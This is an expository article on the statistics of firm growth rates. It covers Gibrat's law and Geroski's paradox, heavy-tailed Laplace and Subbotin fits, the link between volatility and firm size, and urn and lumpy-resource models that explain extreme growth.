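# Low persistence and heavy tails of firm growth rates

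## What does it mean to say that firms grow at random?

A firm's growth is the change in its size over time. Economists usually measure size by sales or number of employees. The statistical study of firm growth goes back to the French engineer Robert Gibrat, who proposed in 1931 that a firm's proportional growth does not depend on its size. The economist Paul Geroski surveyed later work in *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice* and concluded that most of it suggests growth rates are simply random.

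This is odd, because firms differ from one another in lasting ways. Some have lower costs or better engineers than their rivals for decades, and their profits reflect it. Geroski, Machin and Walters (1996), in *Corporate Growth and Profitability*, followed 271 large British firms from 1976 to 1982 and split the variation in their results into differences between firms and differences between years within each firm. Differences between firms accounted for more than 90% of the variation in profitability but only 17% of the variation in growth. Chance alone would produce about 14% (a seventh), because each firm had seven yearly growth rates. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2013), in *Growth paths and survival chances*, found much the same among 6,247 British start-ups tracked over six years. Every possible sequence of better and worse years turned up about equally often, as it would with coin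 tosses.

Knudsen, Levinthal and Winter (2017), in *Systematic Differences and Random Rates*, call this conflict "Geroski's paradox". If some firms are persistently better than others, we would expect them to grow persistently faster, but they do not.

### How economists measure growth

A firm's growth rate, in most of this literature, is the change in the natural logarithm of its size from one year to the next:

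g(t) = ln S(t) − ln S(t−1)

where S is sales or employees. For small changes this is almost the same as the percentage change (a rise of 5% gives 0.049), but logarithms treat gains and losses evenly. A firm that doubles has a growth rate of 0.69 and a firm that halves has one of −0.69, so the two cancel, as they should.

Take an invented firm with sales of 100, 150 and 120 in three successive years.

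| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| Firm's growth rate | | 0.405 | −0.223 |
| Average growth rate in its industry | | 0.100 | −0.050 |
| Growth relative to the industry | | 0.305 | −0.173 |

A firm that grows 50% and then shrinks 20% ends up 20% larger, although the percentages add up to 30%. Its logarithmic growth rates add up correctly: 0.405 − 0.223 = 0.182, which is the natural logarithm of 1.2.

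In *Long-Term Firm Growth*, a study of American manufacturers from 1959 to 2015, Dosi, Grazzi and colleagues (2019) take the logarithm of each firm's sales and subtract the average of that logarithm across its industry in the same year. If the industry contains the same firms in both of the years between which growth is measured, this amounts to subtracting the industry's average growth rate. The subtraction removes influences common to all the firms, chiefly inflation and the business cycle. These can be large. Sales of the British firms that Geroski and colleagues studied grew by 11.4% a year on average, but inflation in those years ran between 7% and more than 20%, so much of that growth was rising prices. The adjusted rate measures growth relative to rivals, so a firm that expands can have a negative rate if its industry is growing faster.

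Statisticians measure the spread of firms' growth rates with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as growth. *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation* (Coad, 2006) reports that sales growth among 10,000 French manufacturing firms in 1997 had a mean of 0.036 and a standard deviation of 0.234. A firm's growth rate therefore typically differed from the average by more than six times the average.

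### Gibrat's law

Let s(t) be the logarithm of a firm's size in year t. Gibrat's law then starts from the equation

s(t+1) = α + θs(t) + ε(t)

Here α is the growth common to all firms in the industry, θ (theta) determines how a firm's present size affects its size next year, and ε(t) is a shock, meaning everything that affects this firm this year but not the industry as a whole. The strong form of the law makes two claims about this equation.

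One is that θ = 1. Subtracting s(t) from both sides then leaves s(t+1) − s(t) = α + ε(t), so the growth rate doesn't depend on size. A firm with ten employees and a firm with ten thousand have the same chance of growing by 10%. If θ were 0.9, a firm ten times as large as another would grow more slowly by 0.23 a year on average (0.1 times the natural logarithm of 10). The gap between them would steadily close, as one would expect if firms in each industry moved towards some best size. If θ were above 1, large firms would grow faster than small ones and the industry would drift towards monopoly. In the studies that Dosi and colleagues review, θ = 1 is a reasonable approximation for medium-sized and large firms, while small firms, or at least those that survive, tend to grow faster.

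The other claim is that each firm draws its shock ε every year from the same distribution, with a mean of zero, independently of its earlier draws. This can be false even if θ = 1. If firms that grew fast last year tended to grow fast again, whatever their size, growth would depend on past growth but not on size.

The usual check on independence is the autocorrelation, the correlation between firms' growth in one period and their growth in an earlier one. It runs from −1 to 1. If it is 0.3 and growth rates are equally spread out in both years, a firm that grew faster than average by 0.20 last year will, on average, grow faster than average by 0.06 this year, and last year's growth accounts for 9% of the variation in this year's (0.3 squared). A negative value means that fast years tend to be followed by slow ones. Zero means that there is no linear relationship between growth in the two periods.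 This is a weaker condition than independence. If firms that have large swings one year also tend to have large swings the next, but each swing is equally likely to be up or down regardless of the last one's direction, the autocorrelation is zero even though the shocks are not independent.

### The bell curve as a benchmark

Neither claim determines the shape of the distribution of yearly growth rates. That requires the further assumption that a year's growth is the sum of the effects of many small, independent events, such as winning an order, losing a customer or having a machine out of action for a week. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), almost regardless of how the individual effects are distributed, provided none dominates the rest.

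The same theorem, applied across years, gives the distribution of firm sizes. With θ = 1 the equation chains together into

s(T) = s(0) + αT + ε(0) + ε(1) + … + ε(T−1)

so the logarithm of size is itself a sum of independent shocks and becomes roughly normal. Size is then lognormal, a lopsided distribution with many small firms and a few very large ones. Coad writes the same idea as a product, in which a firm's size is its starting size multiplied by one growth factor after another.

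The variances of independent shocks add up, so the spread of sizes never stops increasing. Suppose a thousand identical firms start at the same size and receive shocks with a standard deviation of 0.2 a year. After 25 years the standard deviation of log size is 1 (0.2 times the square root of 25), and a firm one standard deviation above the middle is about seven times as large as a firm one standard deviation below it. After a century it is 55 times as large, even though no firm was ever better than any other. Geroski and colleagues note that this implies markets become more and more concentrated unless something holds the large firms back. Real firm sizes are lopsided, but this is weak evidence for the law because other processes produce the same result. An overview of the empirical literature, *Gibrat's Law*, mentions one such process, the arrival of new firms that are already large.

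A normal distribution fits yearly growth rates badly. One with the mean and standard deviation of Coad's French firms in 1997 would place one firm in a hundred below −0.51 and one in a hundred above 0.58. The actual marks were −0.69 and 0.77, which means that one firm in a hundred lost about half its sales or more, and one in a hundred more than doubled them. A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are far more frequent than in a normal distribution with the same variance. A common measure is the kurtosis, which gives great weight to extremes by averaging the fourth power of the distances from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while the French firms' growth in 1997 had one of 25.7. The middle of the distribution is unusual too. According to the survey *Firm Growth*, most firms have "marginal growth rates" while a few grow or decline spectacularly, and the distribution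 looks like a tent on a logarithmic vertical axis.

Heavy tails are evidence against the idea that a firm's growth in a given year is made up of many small independent events. Growth could still be independent from one year to the next, because independent draws can come from a heavy-tailed distribution.

### Unpredictable, independent, uncaused

The word "random" covers several different claims in this literature, and some of the disagreement comes from moving between them.

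Growth may be random in the sense that nobody can predict it from the available data. Economists judge this by R-squared, the share of the variation in growth that a model explains. *Predicting Business Growth* (Nana-Cheraa, Papazoglou and Roper, 2026), which reviews recent work, reports that ordinary regressions often have an R-squared below 0.09. Geroski and colleagues reached only 0.186 with 28 explanatory variables and a separate constant for every firm. But a low R-squared depends partly on the method. *Is firm growth random?* (2019) compares two methods on the same 168,055 Belgian and Dutch firms. Linear regression explained 5 to 6% of the variation in growth, while a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can fit nonlinear relationships, explained 16 to 23%. Some of the variation that had seemed random therefore followed patterns that linear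 regression missed, though the random forest still left more than three quarters unexplained.

Growth may also be random in the sense of being independent over time. Gibrat's law includes this claim, which can be tested, though the result depends on the researcher's choices. Derbyshire and Garnsey (2014), in *Firm growth and the illusion of randomness*, objected that randomness can be an artefact of method. They criticised, among other work, the coin-toss result for British start-ups, which relied on sorting each year's growth into just two classes, above or below the median. Coad and colleagues responded in 2015 by using three classes. Schneck, Werner and Wolter (2021), in *A replication study on growth paths of young firms*, repeated the three-class exercise on 895,459 young German firms and again found the sequences spread almost evenly, so the result does not seem to be an artefact of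 using two classes. The choice of period also matters. Among Coad's French firms, the autocorrelation of sales growth was slightly negative from one year to the next but slightly positive between three-year periods, and the calendar year is not a natural unit for measuring business growth. Coad and colleagues describe growth paths as "close to random", which they consider a better approximation than determinism.

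Records of growth rates cannot show whether growth is uncaused, because a series of fully caused events looks random to anyone who does not know the causes. Geroski and colleagues apply this argument to firms. A firm chooses its output according to the profits it expects. If it forms that expectation from all the information it has, the expectation will change only when something surprising happens, because it already accounts for anything foreseeable. Output therefore changes in response to surprises, and where adjusting output costs little, growth is as unpredictable as the surprises are, even though each change has a cause that a manager could explain afterwards. Geroski (2005), in *Understanding the implications of empirical work on corporate growth rates*, extended the argument to models of learning, research and diversification, and found that they more or less predict random growth.

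The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the argument for it. Geroski and colleagues used changes in a firm's stock market value as a proxy for changes in its expected profit. A 10% rise in value was associated with less than 1% of extra growth at first and about 2.7% in the long run. Firms also seemed to respond to changes in value that were predictable from past data, although under this mechanism they should already have allowed for them.

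### What depends on the answer

Capability theories of the firm hold that firms differ in their know-how and routines, which change slowly and are hard to copy. Dosi and colleagues write that a general lack of persistence in growth would be "a serious blow" to such theories, and Geroski's survey concluded that random growth is inconsistent with the closely related resource-based theory. But a lasting advantage need not produce lasting growth. Dosi and colleagues give the example of the iPhone. A successful product raises demand for a while, but then rivals imitate it and the market fills up, so the firm needs a stream of further successes to keep growing faster than the rest. In a model by Knudsen and colleagues, a low-cost firm grows until it reaches the market share its costs warrant, then stops. Its superiority remains visible in its size, but its later growth reflects only shocks. Random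 growth in a mature industry therefore refutes the idea that better firms always grow faster, but does not rule out lasting differences in how good firms are.

Whether firms grow at random also matters for the common belief that firms that want to grow crowd out those that don't, so that competition fills the economy with firms bent on expansion. This can happen only if wanting to grow has a lasting effect on growth that isn't small compared with the effect of luck. If yearly growth is close to random, the largest firms of a generation may owe their size mostly to luck, and the desire to grow may be no more common among them than among the firms they outgrew.

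A firm's growth is an outcome that can be read from its accounts, while growth-seeking is a disposition to pursue larger size. A firm can grow without seeking to, as when a competitor closes and its customers need another supplier, and it can shrink despite years of trying to grow. Many owners do not seek growth at all. Schneck and colleagues cite earlier research in which the typical small business owner had low ambitions for growth. Managers of large companies are often supposed to give up profit for size because size brings them pay and standing. Geroski and colleagues reasoned that if managers did this systematically, growth and profitability would move in opposite directions, and they found no sign of that. Their finding is evidence against a costly and widespread pursuit of size among the firms they studied, but it is not decisive, since good news about a firm's prospects raises both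 its profits and its growth and could hide a modest trade-off. Whether a firm seeks growth shows in what it aims for and what it gives up to get it, such as the targets it sets and the acquisitions it pays too much for.

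## What shape do firm growth rates have?

Economists knew about the heavy tails long before anyone had a formula for them. In 1926 the economic historian T. S. Ashton wrote that a few British textile firms expanded steadily, while others grew "by a sudden leap". In a 1962 study of British companies, Ian Little found growth rates with a sharp central peak and heavy tails, but admitted, "I do not know what plausible hypothesis explains" the shape (quoted in Coad, 2011, *Firms as Bundles of Discrete Resources*).

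The formula came from a group of mostly physicists at Boston University. In *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (1996), Stanley, Amaral and colleagues compared the yearly growth of firms with similar sales, using all publicly traded US manufacturing companies between 1975 and 1991. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the distribution of growth rates was shaped like a tent, with two nearly straight lines meeting at a peak, whereas a normal distribution would be a parabola.

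Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Scaling behavior in economics* (1996), which extended the period to 1974–1993 and corrected sales for inflation. They sorted firms into classes by initial sales and plotted three of these classes, which together ran from about $2 million to $1 billion. Each class produced a tent, and the tents for larger firms were narrower. When they measured growth in each class from the class average, in units of the class's standard deviation, the points fell roughly on a single curve. The data for each year separately also fitted well. However, the far tails were somewhat heavier than the tent's straight sides imply.

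These samples mixed car makers with drug companies and paper mills, so the tent shape could have come from combining different industries. Amaral and colleagues found the same pattern in two broad groups of industries, but that is a coarse test. In *On the Laplace Distribution of Firm Growth Rates*, Bottazzi and Secchi (2005) studied Italian manufacturers with 20 or more employees in 55 narrow sectors, such as shoes, textiles and furniture. They measured sales growth from 1989 to 1996 relative to the sector average. The distribution of firm sizes differed greatly between sectors, but the distribution of growth rates had nearly the same tent shape in most of them.

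### The Laplace distribution and its family

The tent is a Laplace distribution, whose density is

f(x) = 1/(2a) · exp(−|x − μ|/a)

Here x is the growth rate, μ is the centre of the distribution and a sets its width. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus |x − μ|/a, so it falls in a straight line on each side of the centre. The standard deviation σ is √2 times a.

If growth rates follow a Laplace distribution, the probability that a firm's growth is more than k standard deviations from the centre, in either direction, is exp(−k√2). For k = 4 this is about 0.35%, compared with about 0.006% for a normal distribution. Among 10,000 firms, we would expect about 35 beyond four standard deviations if growth were Laplace and fewer than one if it were normal.

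Both distributions belong to the Subbotin family, which has the density

f(x) = exp(−|(x − μ)/a|^b / b) / (2a · b^(1/b) · Γ(1 + 1/b))

The denominator only makes the total probability equal 1 (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions). The parameter b sets the shape of the distribution. At b = 2, the logarithm of the density falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the centre, as in a normal distribution. At b = 1, it falls in proportion to the distance itself, which gives the Laplace. Below 1, the sides of the tent are steep near the peak and flatter further out.

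| Growth further from the mean than | Normal (b = 2) | Laplace (b = 1) | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.006% | 0.35% | 0.88% |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.0000002% | 0.021% | 0.19% |

Heavier tails come with more firms close to the mean. With b = 0.6, 82% of firms lie within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% in a normal distribution. A few extreme cases account for much of the variance.

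Like a normal distribution, a Laplace distribution understates the extremes of growth among French manufacturers in 1997. With the same mean and standard deviation as the data, it places one firm in a hundred below −0.61 and one in a hundred above 0.68, while the actual thresholds were −0.69 and 0.77. Setting b = 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.76. The kurtosis of the data was 25.7, which is also much closer to the value for b = 0.5 (25.2) than to the value for a Laplace distribution (6). Coad likewise reports estimates of b for French manufacturing that are significantly below 1.

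### Estimates of the shape parameter

Bottazzi and Secchi estimated b to be between 0.85 and 1.2 in almost 80% of the Italian sectors. To test whether chance could explain the departures from 1, they simulated 55 sectors with exactly Laplace-distributed growth rates, matching each real sector's spread and number of firms. The simulated estimates did not quite match the real ones, so the Laplace distribution is a good approximation to these data but not a complete description.

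The growth rates of American firms have heavier tails, which have become heavier over time. Among listed manufacturers, Dosi and colleagues estimated b at about 1 in 1963, 0.7 in 1989 and 0.6 in 2013. Part of this fall may reflect a change in which companies are listed. When Dosi and colleagues fitted the two tails separately within industries, b was about 0.55 for shrinking and 0.57 for growing pharmaceutical firms, compared with 1.03 for shrinking and 0.72 for growing textile firms. If the stock market gained drug companies and lost textile mills, b would therefore fall even without any change in growth within each industry.

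Growth rates measured over longer periods are closer to normal, because they add up the shocks of several years, but the change is slow. Among firms with at least 30 years of records, Dosi and colleagues found that b rose from about 0.75 for one-year growth to no more than 1.1 for ten-year growth. If each firm's ten yearly rates were independent draws from a single distribution with b = 0.75, shared by all firms, their sum would have a kurtosis of about 3.7, which corresponds to b of about 1.5. The actual tails are heavier, so either the years are not independent or the firms do not share one distribution.

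### Larger firms vary less

Firms certainly differ in how much their growth varies. Large firms have steadier growth than small ones, and the relationship is remarkably regular:

σ(S) ∝ S^(−β)

where σ(S) is the standard deviation of growth among firms of size S. Amaral and colleagues estimated β at 0.20 for sales, over a range from less than a thousand dollars to more than a hundred billion. They also measured size by employees, by assets, by the cost of goods sold, and by property, plant and equipment. The estimates for these ranged from 0.18 to 0.20, all with a margin of about 0.03.

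Some decline is to be expected, since a large firm has more products and customers, and their ups and downs partly cancel. Suppose a firm has K equal-sized parts whose growth rates vary independently, each with variance v. The firm's growth rate is then roughly the average of its parts' growth rates, with variance v/K and standard deviation √(v/K). If larger firms differ only in having more parts, K is proportional to S, and β is 0.5.

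The difference between β = 0.5 and β = 0.2 is large. If a small firm's growth has a standard deviation of 0.50, the standard deviation for a firm a hundred times as large would be 0.05 with β = 0.5. With β = 0.2 it is 0.20, because 100^(−0.2) is about 0.4, and a firm would have to be 100,000 times as large as the small one to reach 0.05. Large firms are therefore effectively much less diversified than their size suggests. Their parts may rise and fall together, or a few parts may make up most of the firm.

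Counting parts directly gives a similar result. In *The Growth of Business Firms*, Fu, Pammolli and colleagues used sales records for 189,303 products of 7,184 pharmaceutical firms in 21 countries from 1994 to 2004. The standard deviation of a firm's growth was inversely proportional to its number of products raised to the power 0.28, again well below 0.5.

Other work confirms the exponent. Dosi and colleagues obtained 0.19 for 1965 and 0.20 for 2013. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, obtained 0.20 for 24,233 listed American companies between 1961 and 2020, although the decline was even slower among the very largest firms. *Universal fluctuations in growth dynamics of economic systems* argues that the need for a theoretical explanation is less compelling if such regularities change with economic conditions. By that standard, the exponent is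 a better candidate for explanation than the shape of the tent, because β hardly changed over half a century while b fell from 1 to 0.6.

The exponent also matters for the economy as a whole. If independent shocks averaged out quickly within large firms, those firms would contribute little to national booms and slumps. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) calls the slow decline the "crucial empirical finding" behind the view that the misfortunes of a few giant companies can move national output.

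### Is the tent an effect of pooling?

Because firms differ in volatility, a pooled sample can have heavy tails even if no single firm does. If half of all firms have normally distributed growth with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half have the same with a standard deviation of 0.4, the pooled sample has a standard deviation of 0.29. About 0.18% of its observations lie more than four of these standard deviations from the mean, nearly 30 times as many as in a single normal distribution. Nearly all of these observations come from the more volatile firms, while the less volatile firms create the sharp peak by clustering near the mean.

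Mixing firms of different sizes accounts for only part of the heavy tails. Moran and colleagues simulated normal growth rates with volatilities set by firm size and pooled them. The pooled rates had heavier tails than a normal distribution but lighter tails than the real data. Firms of the same size also differ in volatility, so a fair test of the mixture explanation has to look at individual firms.

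Some American companies have records long enough for Dosi and colleagues to study each firm's growth separately. They took the 225 manufacturers with at least 55 years of data and fitted a distribution to each company's own history, allowing the two tails to have different shapes. Only 4 had growth consistent with a normal distribution in both tails. If the tent shape came entirely from pooling unlike firms, most of the 225 should have had roughly normal growth when taken alone. A normal distribution should also have been hard to rule out, because 55 observations leave a wide margin of error.

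Moran and colleagues reached the same conclusion by dividing each firm's growth rates by that firm's volatility. This puts steady and erratic firms on the same scale, so a mixture of normal distributions should become a single normal one. The tails became thinner relative to the spread but remained heavier than normal for firms of every size, including the largest, where the central limit theorem should work best.

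The single-firm results rule out fixed differences in volatility between firms as the only cause of heavy tails, but they leave some room for the pooling explanation because a firm's volatility can also change during its life. With β = 0.2, a company that grows a hundredfold would be two and a half times as volatile at the start as at the end. Its 55-year record would mix periods of high and low volatility, which alone could produce heavy tails. Companies that survive for 55 years are also unusual, so they may not represent firms in general.

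Another problem is that short records make heavy tails hard to see. In *Do firms share the same functional form of their growth rate distribution?*, Lunardi, Miccichè and colleagues (2011) simulated 10,000 firms with eight years of Laplace-distributed growth rates each, and rescaled every series by its own mean and standard deviation. The pooled result looked more like a normal distribution than a Laplace one, because an extreme year raises the standard deviation by which it is divided. Among eight observations, none can lie more than about 2.5 standard deviations from their mean, however extreme it is. Moran and colleagues found heavy tails even though rescaling tends to hide them, which makes their finding stronger evidence.

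Lunardi and colleagues designed a test that allows for this distortion by treating simulated firms the same way as real ones. They applied it to European and American listed manufacturers with records of 8 to 18 years. For most groups that spanned all of manufacturing, they rejected the hypothesis that all the firms had growth distributions of the same shape, but they could not reject it within narrower subsectors. That may mean that similar firms share a shape, but the narrower groups are also smaller, and in their simulations the test often failed to detect differences when there were few firms and few years.

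### How far out does the tent extend?

Researchers agree that the distribution of firm growth rates has heavier tails than a normal distribution. They disagree about how quickly the density falls in the far tails, where there are few observations.

Fu and colleagues proposed a distribution with a Laplace-like centre and much heavier wings. Besides the pharmaceutical data they used all listed American firms from 1973 to 2004 and the national output of 195 countries. Their formula, for growth g measured from its average, is

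P(g) ≈ 2V / [√(g² + 2V) · (|g| + √(g² + 2V))²]

where V sets the width. Close to zero this falls in a straight line on each side, which gives the same pointed peak as a Laplace distribution. For large g it approaches V/(2|g|³), a power law with exponent 3. According to Pammolli, Fu and colleagues, in *A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates*, the Laplace curve fits only down to about a tenth of the height of the peak. In a Laplace distribution that range contains 90% of firms, so the dispute concerns roughly the outermost tenth. They add that young, small firms with one or a few products fill the tails, while large firms with many products shape the centre.

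Williams, Pinto and Park (2015), in *Global evidence on the distribution of firm growth rates*, went further. Using a richer database than earlier studies and testing more candidate distributions, they found that the Cauchy distribution fits best. Its density is

f(x) = 1 / (πc · [1 + ((x − μ)/c)²])

where c sets the width. In the far tails this falls only with the square of the distance.

The practical difference is how rare the most extreme growth rates are. Under a Laplace distribution, growth beyond eight standard deviations is nearly 300 times as rare as growth beyond four. Doubling the distance from the center makes such growth only four times as rare in the power-law wings proposed by Fu and colleagues, and only twice as rare far out in a Cauchy distribution.

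If the power-law wings continued forever, the variance of growth would be infinite, and a Cauchy distribution has neither a variance nor a mean. Real firms cannot grow or shrink without limit in a year, so the wings must end, and any sample has a finite variance. But a handful of firms may determine that variance, so the estimate will vary widely from sample to sample. The ordinary autocorrelation has the same problem because it depends on variances.

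Some of the disagreement comes from the small size of the older samples. The smallest Italian sectors had 45 firms with seven yearly changes each, or 315 growth rates. A Laplace distribution would place about one of these beyond four standard deviations, so an estimate of b from such data mostly describes the middle of the distribution. The family of distributions used to estimate b also excludes power laws and the Cauchy. The large databases provide better evidence on the tails and favour tails heavier than Laplace, but exactly how fast they decline remains unsettled.

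### What the records count as growth

Most of the American evidence comes from Compustat, a database of listed companies, which tend to be large. In the sample that Moran and colleagues used, average sales were about $450 million a quarter in 2012 prices. The Italian data include much smaller firms but leave out those with fewer than 20 employees, which are the majority of firms in most economies. The tent may also not be symmetric everywhere. Coad cites work on Danish firms in which the Laplace fitted the growing side of the distribution better than the shrinking side.

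Mergers also create extreme values. If a company buys a rival of its own size, its sales double and its growth rate is 0.69, although the two businesses together have not grown. The rival disappears from the records, so no matching decline appears. A company that sells or spins off a large division shows a similarly artificial drop in sales. Dosi and colleagues could not separate acquisitions from internal growth, a limitation they say most studies share. Some of the heaviness of the tails therefore reflects changes in who owns a business rather than how much it sells, but these data cannot show how much.

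Bankruptcy has the opposite effect, because it removes extreme declines. A logarithmic growth rate requires sales in both years, so a firm that closes drops out of the distribution instead of appearing at its far left. In Compustat, a firm may disappear because it failed, merged or changed its name. Amaral and colleagues found that a firm's chance of leaving the database was nearly independent of its size, and that the spread of firm sizes stayed the same for 20 years. Gibrat's law alone would have widened that spread steadily, and Amaral and colleagues point to entry and exit as factors the law omits.

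Very small starting values can produce enormous growth rates. Moran and colleagues report that in about one case in a thousand, sales rose or fell by a factor of more than 150 within a year. A young drug company could grow about this much by selling $20,000 worth of goods in one quarter and $3 million in the same quarter a year later. That growth is real, but it is a poor guide to how an established business expands. Studies that set a minimum size will find lighter tails than studies that do not, which makes estimates of b hard to compare between them.

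The choice between sales and employees as the measure of size matters least for large firms. Amaral and colleagues found similar tent-shaped distributions for both, and Coad shows heavy-tailed employment growth among listed American firms in 1980–81, 1990–91 and 2000–01. In small firms the two measures can differ a lot, because the number of employees changes in whole numbers. A business with five employees cannot have an employment growth rate between 0 and 0.18, which is its rate if it gains one person. If its sales rise by 8% in a year, its employment may not change, and many such years make the peak of the tent sharper for employment than for sales.

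## Why are extreme growth rates so common?

Yearly growth rates would be roughly normally distributed if every firm went through a similar number of small, independent events each year. Explanations of the heavy tails drop at least one of these conditions. Some events may be large compared with the firm, one event may trigger others, or firms may differ widely in how many events they go through and in how much of their business a single event affects.

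### Growth in large pieces

Firms often grow through lumpy opportunities, which come in one large, indivisible piece, such as a new plant, a major contract or an acquisition. Most studies instead treat firm growth as smooth, a view that *Lumps, Bumps and Jumps in the Firm Growth Process* (Coad, 2022) compares to squeezing toothpaste out of a tube.

Dosi and colleagues measured how uneven growth is within each firm. For listed American manufacturers with complete records from 1975 to 2004, they expressed each year's change in inflation-adjusted sales as a share of the firm's total change over the 30 years. The largest single year contributed about 40% on average and about 30% in the median firm, compared with 3.3% if the firm had grown by the same amount every year. Employment growth was even more uneven, with the largest year contributing more than half of the total in the median firm.

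The shares exaggerate the role of the best year because declines are subtracted from the total. For example, a hypothetical firm that gains 160 in its good years and loses 60 in its bad ones grows by 100. If it gained 40 in its best year, that is 40% of its net growth but only 25% of its gains. The changes are also measured in dollars, so the same percentage growth counts for more in an expanding firm's later years, when the firm is larger.

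Normally distributed growth could produce similar shares. The largest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation of yearly changes is five times their mean, the best year is about 11 times an average year, or 37% of the total for 30 average years. A ratio of five is not unusual; among Coad's French manufacturers, it was more than six. The shares therefore show that growth is very uneven, but they are weak evidence that extreme years are more frequent than in a normal distribution. Individual firms' growth histories are better evidence, because almost none of the 225 manufacturers with the longest records had normally distributed growth.

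### When one addition forces others

The economist Edith Penrose gave a reason for uneven growth in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Many of a firm's resources, such as machines, skilled staff and managers, come only in whole units, and their capacities do not match. Coad quotes her conclusion that a firm uses all its resources fully only at an output equal to the least common multiple of their capacities.

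Suppose a machine makes 300 units a week and a packing line handles 400. The smallest output that keeps everything busy is 1,200 units a week, with four machines and three packing lines. A firm with one of each makes 300 units, and its packing line is idle a quarter of the time. That makes a second machine attractive, but two machines make 600 units, which is too many for one packing line. If the firm adds a second line, that line has spare capacity, which makes a third machine attractive. Until the firm reaches 1,200 units, each purchase shifts the bottleneck and leaves some capacity idle, and Penrose calls this idle capacity "an incentive to expand".

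Coad built a model of hiring on this idea. Each manager can supervise at most α people, and the firm never employs more managers than it needs. When it adds a production worker, there is a probability of 1/α that every supervisor already has a full team, in which case the firm must also hire a supervisor. The new supervisor needs a manager, and with probability 1/α the managers at that level have full teams too. The probability of at least k hires in total is therefore

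P(hires ≥ k) = (1/α)^(k−1)

With teams of five, the firm makes one hire 80% of the time, two hires 16% of the time and three 3.2% of the time. Each additional hire makes the outcome one-fifth as likely, so the probabilities fall in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A firm that loses a worker cuts managers in the same way, which produces the other side of the tent-shaped distribution.

This mechanism produces a distribution with the right shape, but not extreme growth rates. With teams of five, a firm with a thousand employees has about five levels of management, so one new worker can trigger at most about six hires. That is well under 1% of the workforce, so larger jumps must come from larger indivisible resources.

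Coad's second model adds machines and plants. In its baseline version, one plant can hold about 30 machines, 45 production workers and seven supervisors. Demand rises by a steady 1% each period and the firm always chooses the most profitable combination of whole units, but its output moves in jumps. Over 200 simulated periods, output grew by at least 1% in only 77, by at least 4% in 11 and by at least 8% in two. Although nothing in the model is random and the firm knows its demand exactly, profit growth accounted for no more than about 5% of the variation in output growth.

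The simulation illustrates well how growth can look erratic when every decision has a clear reason. It does less to explain the extremes in the data, where one French manufacturer in a hundred more than doubled its sales in a year. Coad had to search for the most profitable combinations by trial because standard methods could not handle whole units. Coad also could not establish how much the results depend on the chosen parameters.

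### Opportunities that cluster

Extreme growth can also occur when many small opportunities go to the same firm. In earlier models by Herbert Simon and John Sutton, every existing firm had the same chance of winning each of a limited number of business opportunities. Bottazzi and Secchi, in *Explaining the Distribution of Firms Growth Rates*, changed this rule so that each opportunity a firm wins raises its chance of winning the next. They had in mind economies of scale, accumulated knowledge and networks of users, which can all help a successful firm succeed again.

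Their model works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. Put one ball in the urn for each of N firms.
2. Draw a ball at random. The firm it belongs to wins an opportunity.
3. Return the ball and add another one for the same firm.
4. Repeat until all M opportunities are gone.

With three firms, A, B and C, and six opportunities, A wins the first with probability 1/3. The urn then holds four balls, two of them A's, so A wins the second with probability 2/4. If A keeps winning, its later chances are 3/5, 4/6, 5/7 and 6/8. Multiplying the six probabilities gives A a 1/28 chance, or 3.6%, of winning every opportunity. If the draws were independent, that chance would be (1/3)^6, or about 0.1%.

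There are 28 ways to divide six opportunities among three firms, and the urn makes all of them equally likely. Seven of the 28 leave firm A with nothing, six leave it with one opportunity, and so on.

| Opportunities won by firm A | Urn | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 32.9% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 1.6% |
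| 6 | 3.6% | 0.1% |

Firms average two opportunities in both columns. Independent draws leave most firms near that average, whereas with the urn a firm is most likely to get no opportunities, and large numbers of them are much more common. Physicists call the urn's distribution the Bose–Einstein distribution. When there are many firms, it becomes a geometric distribution, in which each additional opportunity lowers the probability by the same factor.

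In the second half of the model, each opportunity adds a small random shock, with a mean of zero, to the logarithm of the firm's size. If a firm wins m opportunities, its growth is the sum of m + 1 shocks, one for each opportunity and one for its original ball.

### From a geometric number of shocks to a Laplace distribution

When the number of shocks follows a geometric distribution, each shock has the same probability p of being the last, regardless of what happened before. The average number of shocks is then 1/p, so each shock must have variance pσ² for the sum to have variance σ².

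The distribution of the sum follows from its characteristic function. For a random quantity x, this is the average of exp(ikx), where i is the square root of −1 and k is any number. It identifies a distribution completely, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of theirs. Let φ be the characteristic function of one shock and G that of the firm's growth. After the first shock, either the year's shocks are over (probability p) or the process starts afresh (probability 1 − p). Hence

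G = φ · [p + (1 − p)G], which gives G = pφ / [1 − (1 − p)φ]

For small shocks, φ is approximately 1 − pσ²k²/2. Substituting this and letting p shrink towards zero gives

G = 1 / (1 + σ²k²/2)

which is the characteristic function of a Laplace distribution with variance σ². The shape of the individual shocks has dropped out, just as it does in the central limit theorem.

If every firm instead received the same number of shocks, n, each with variance σ²/n, the characteristic function would be (1 − σ²k²/2n)^n. As n increases, this approaches exp(−σ²k²/2), the characteristic function of a normal distribution. Independent draws come close to this case because they give firms similar numbers of opportunities.

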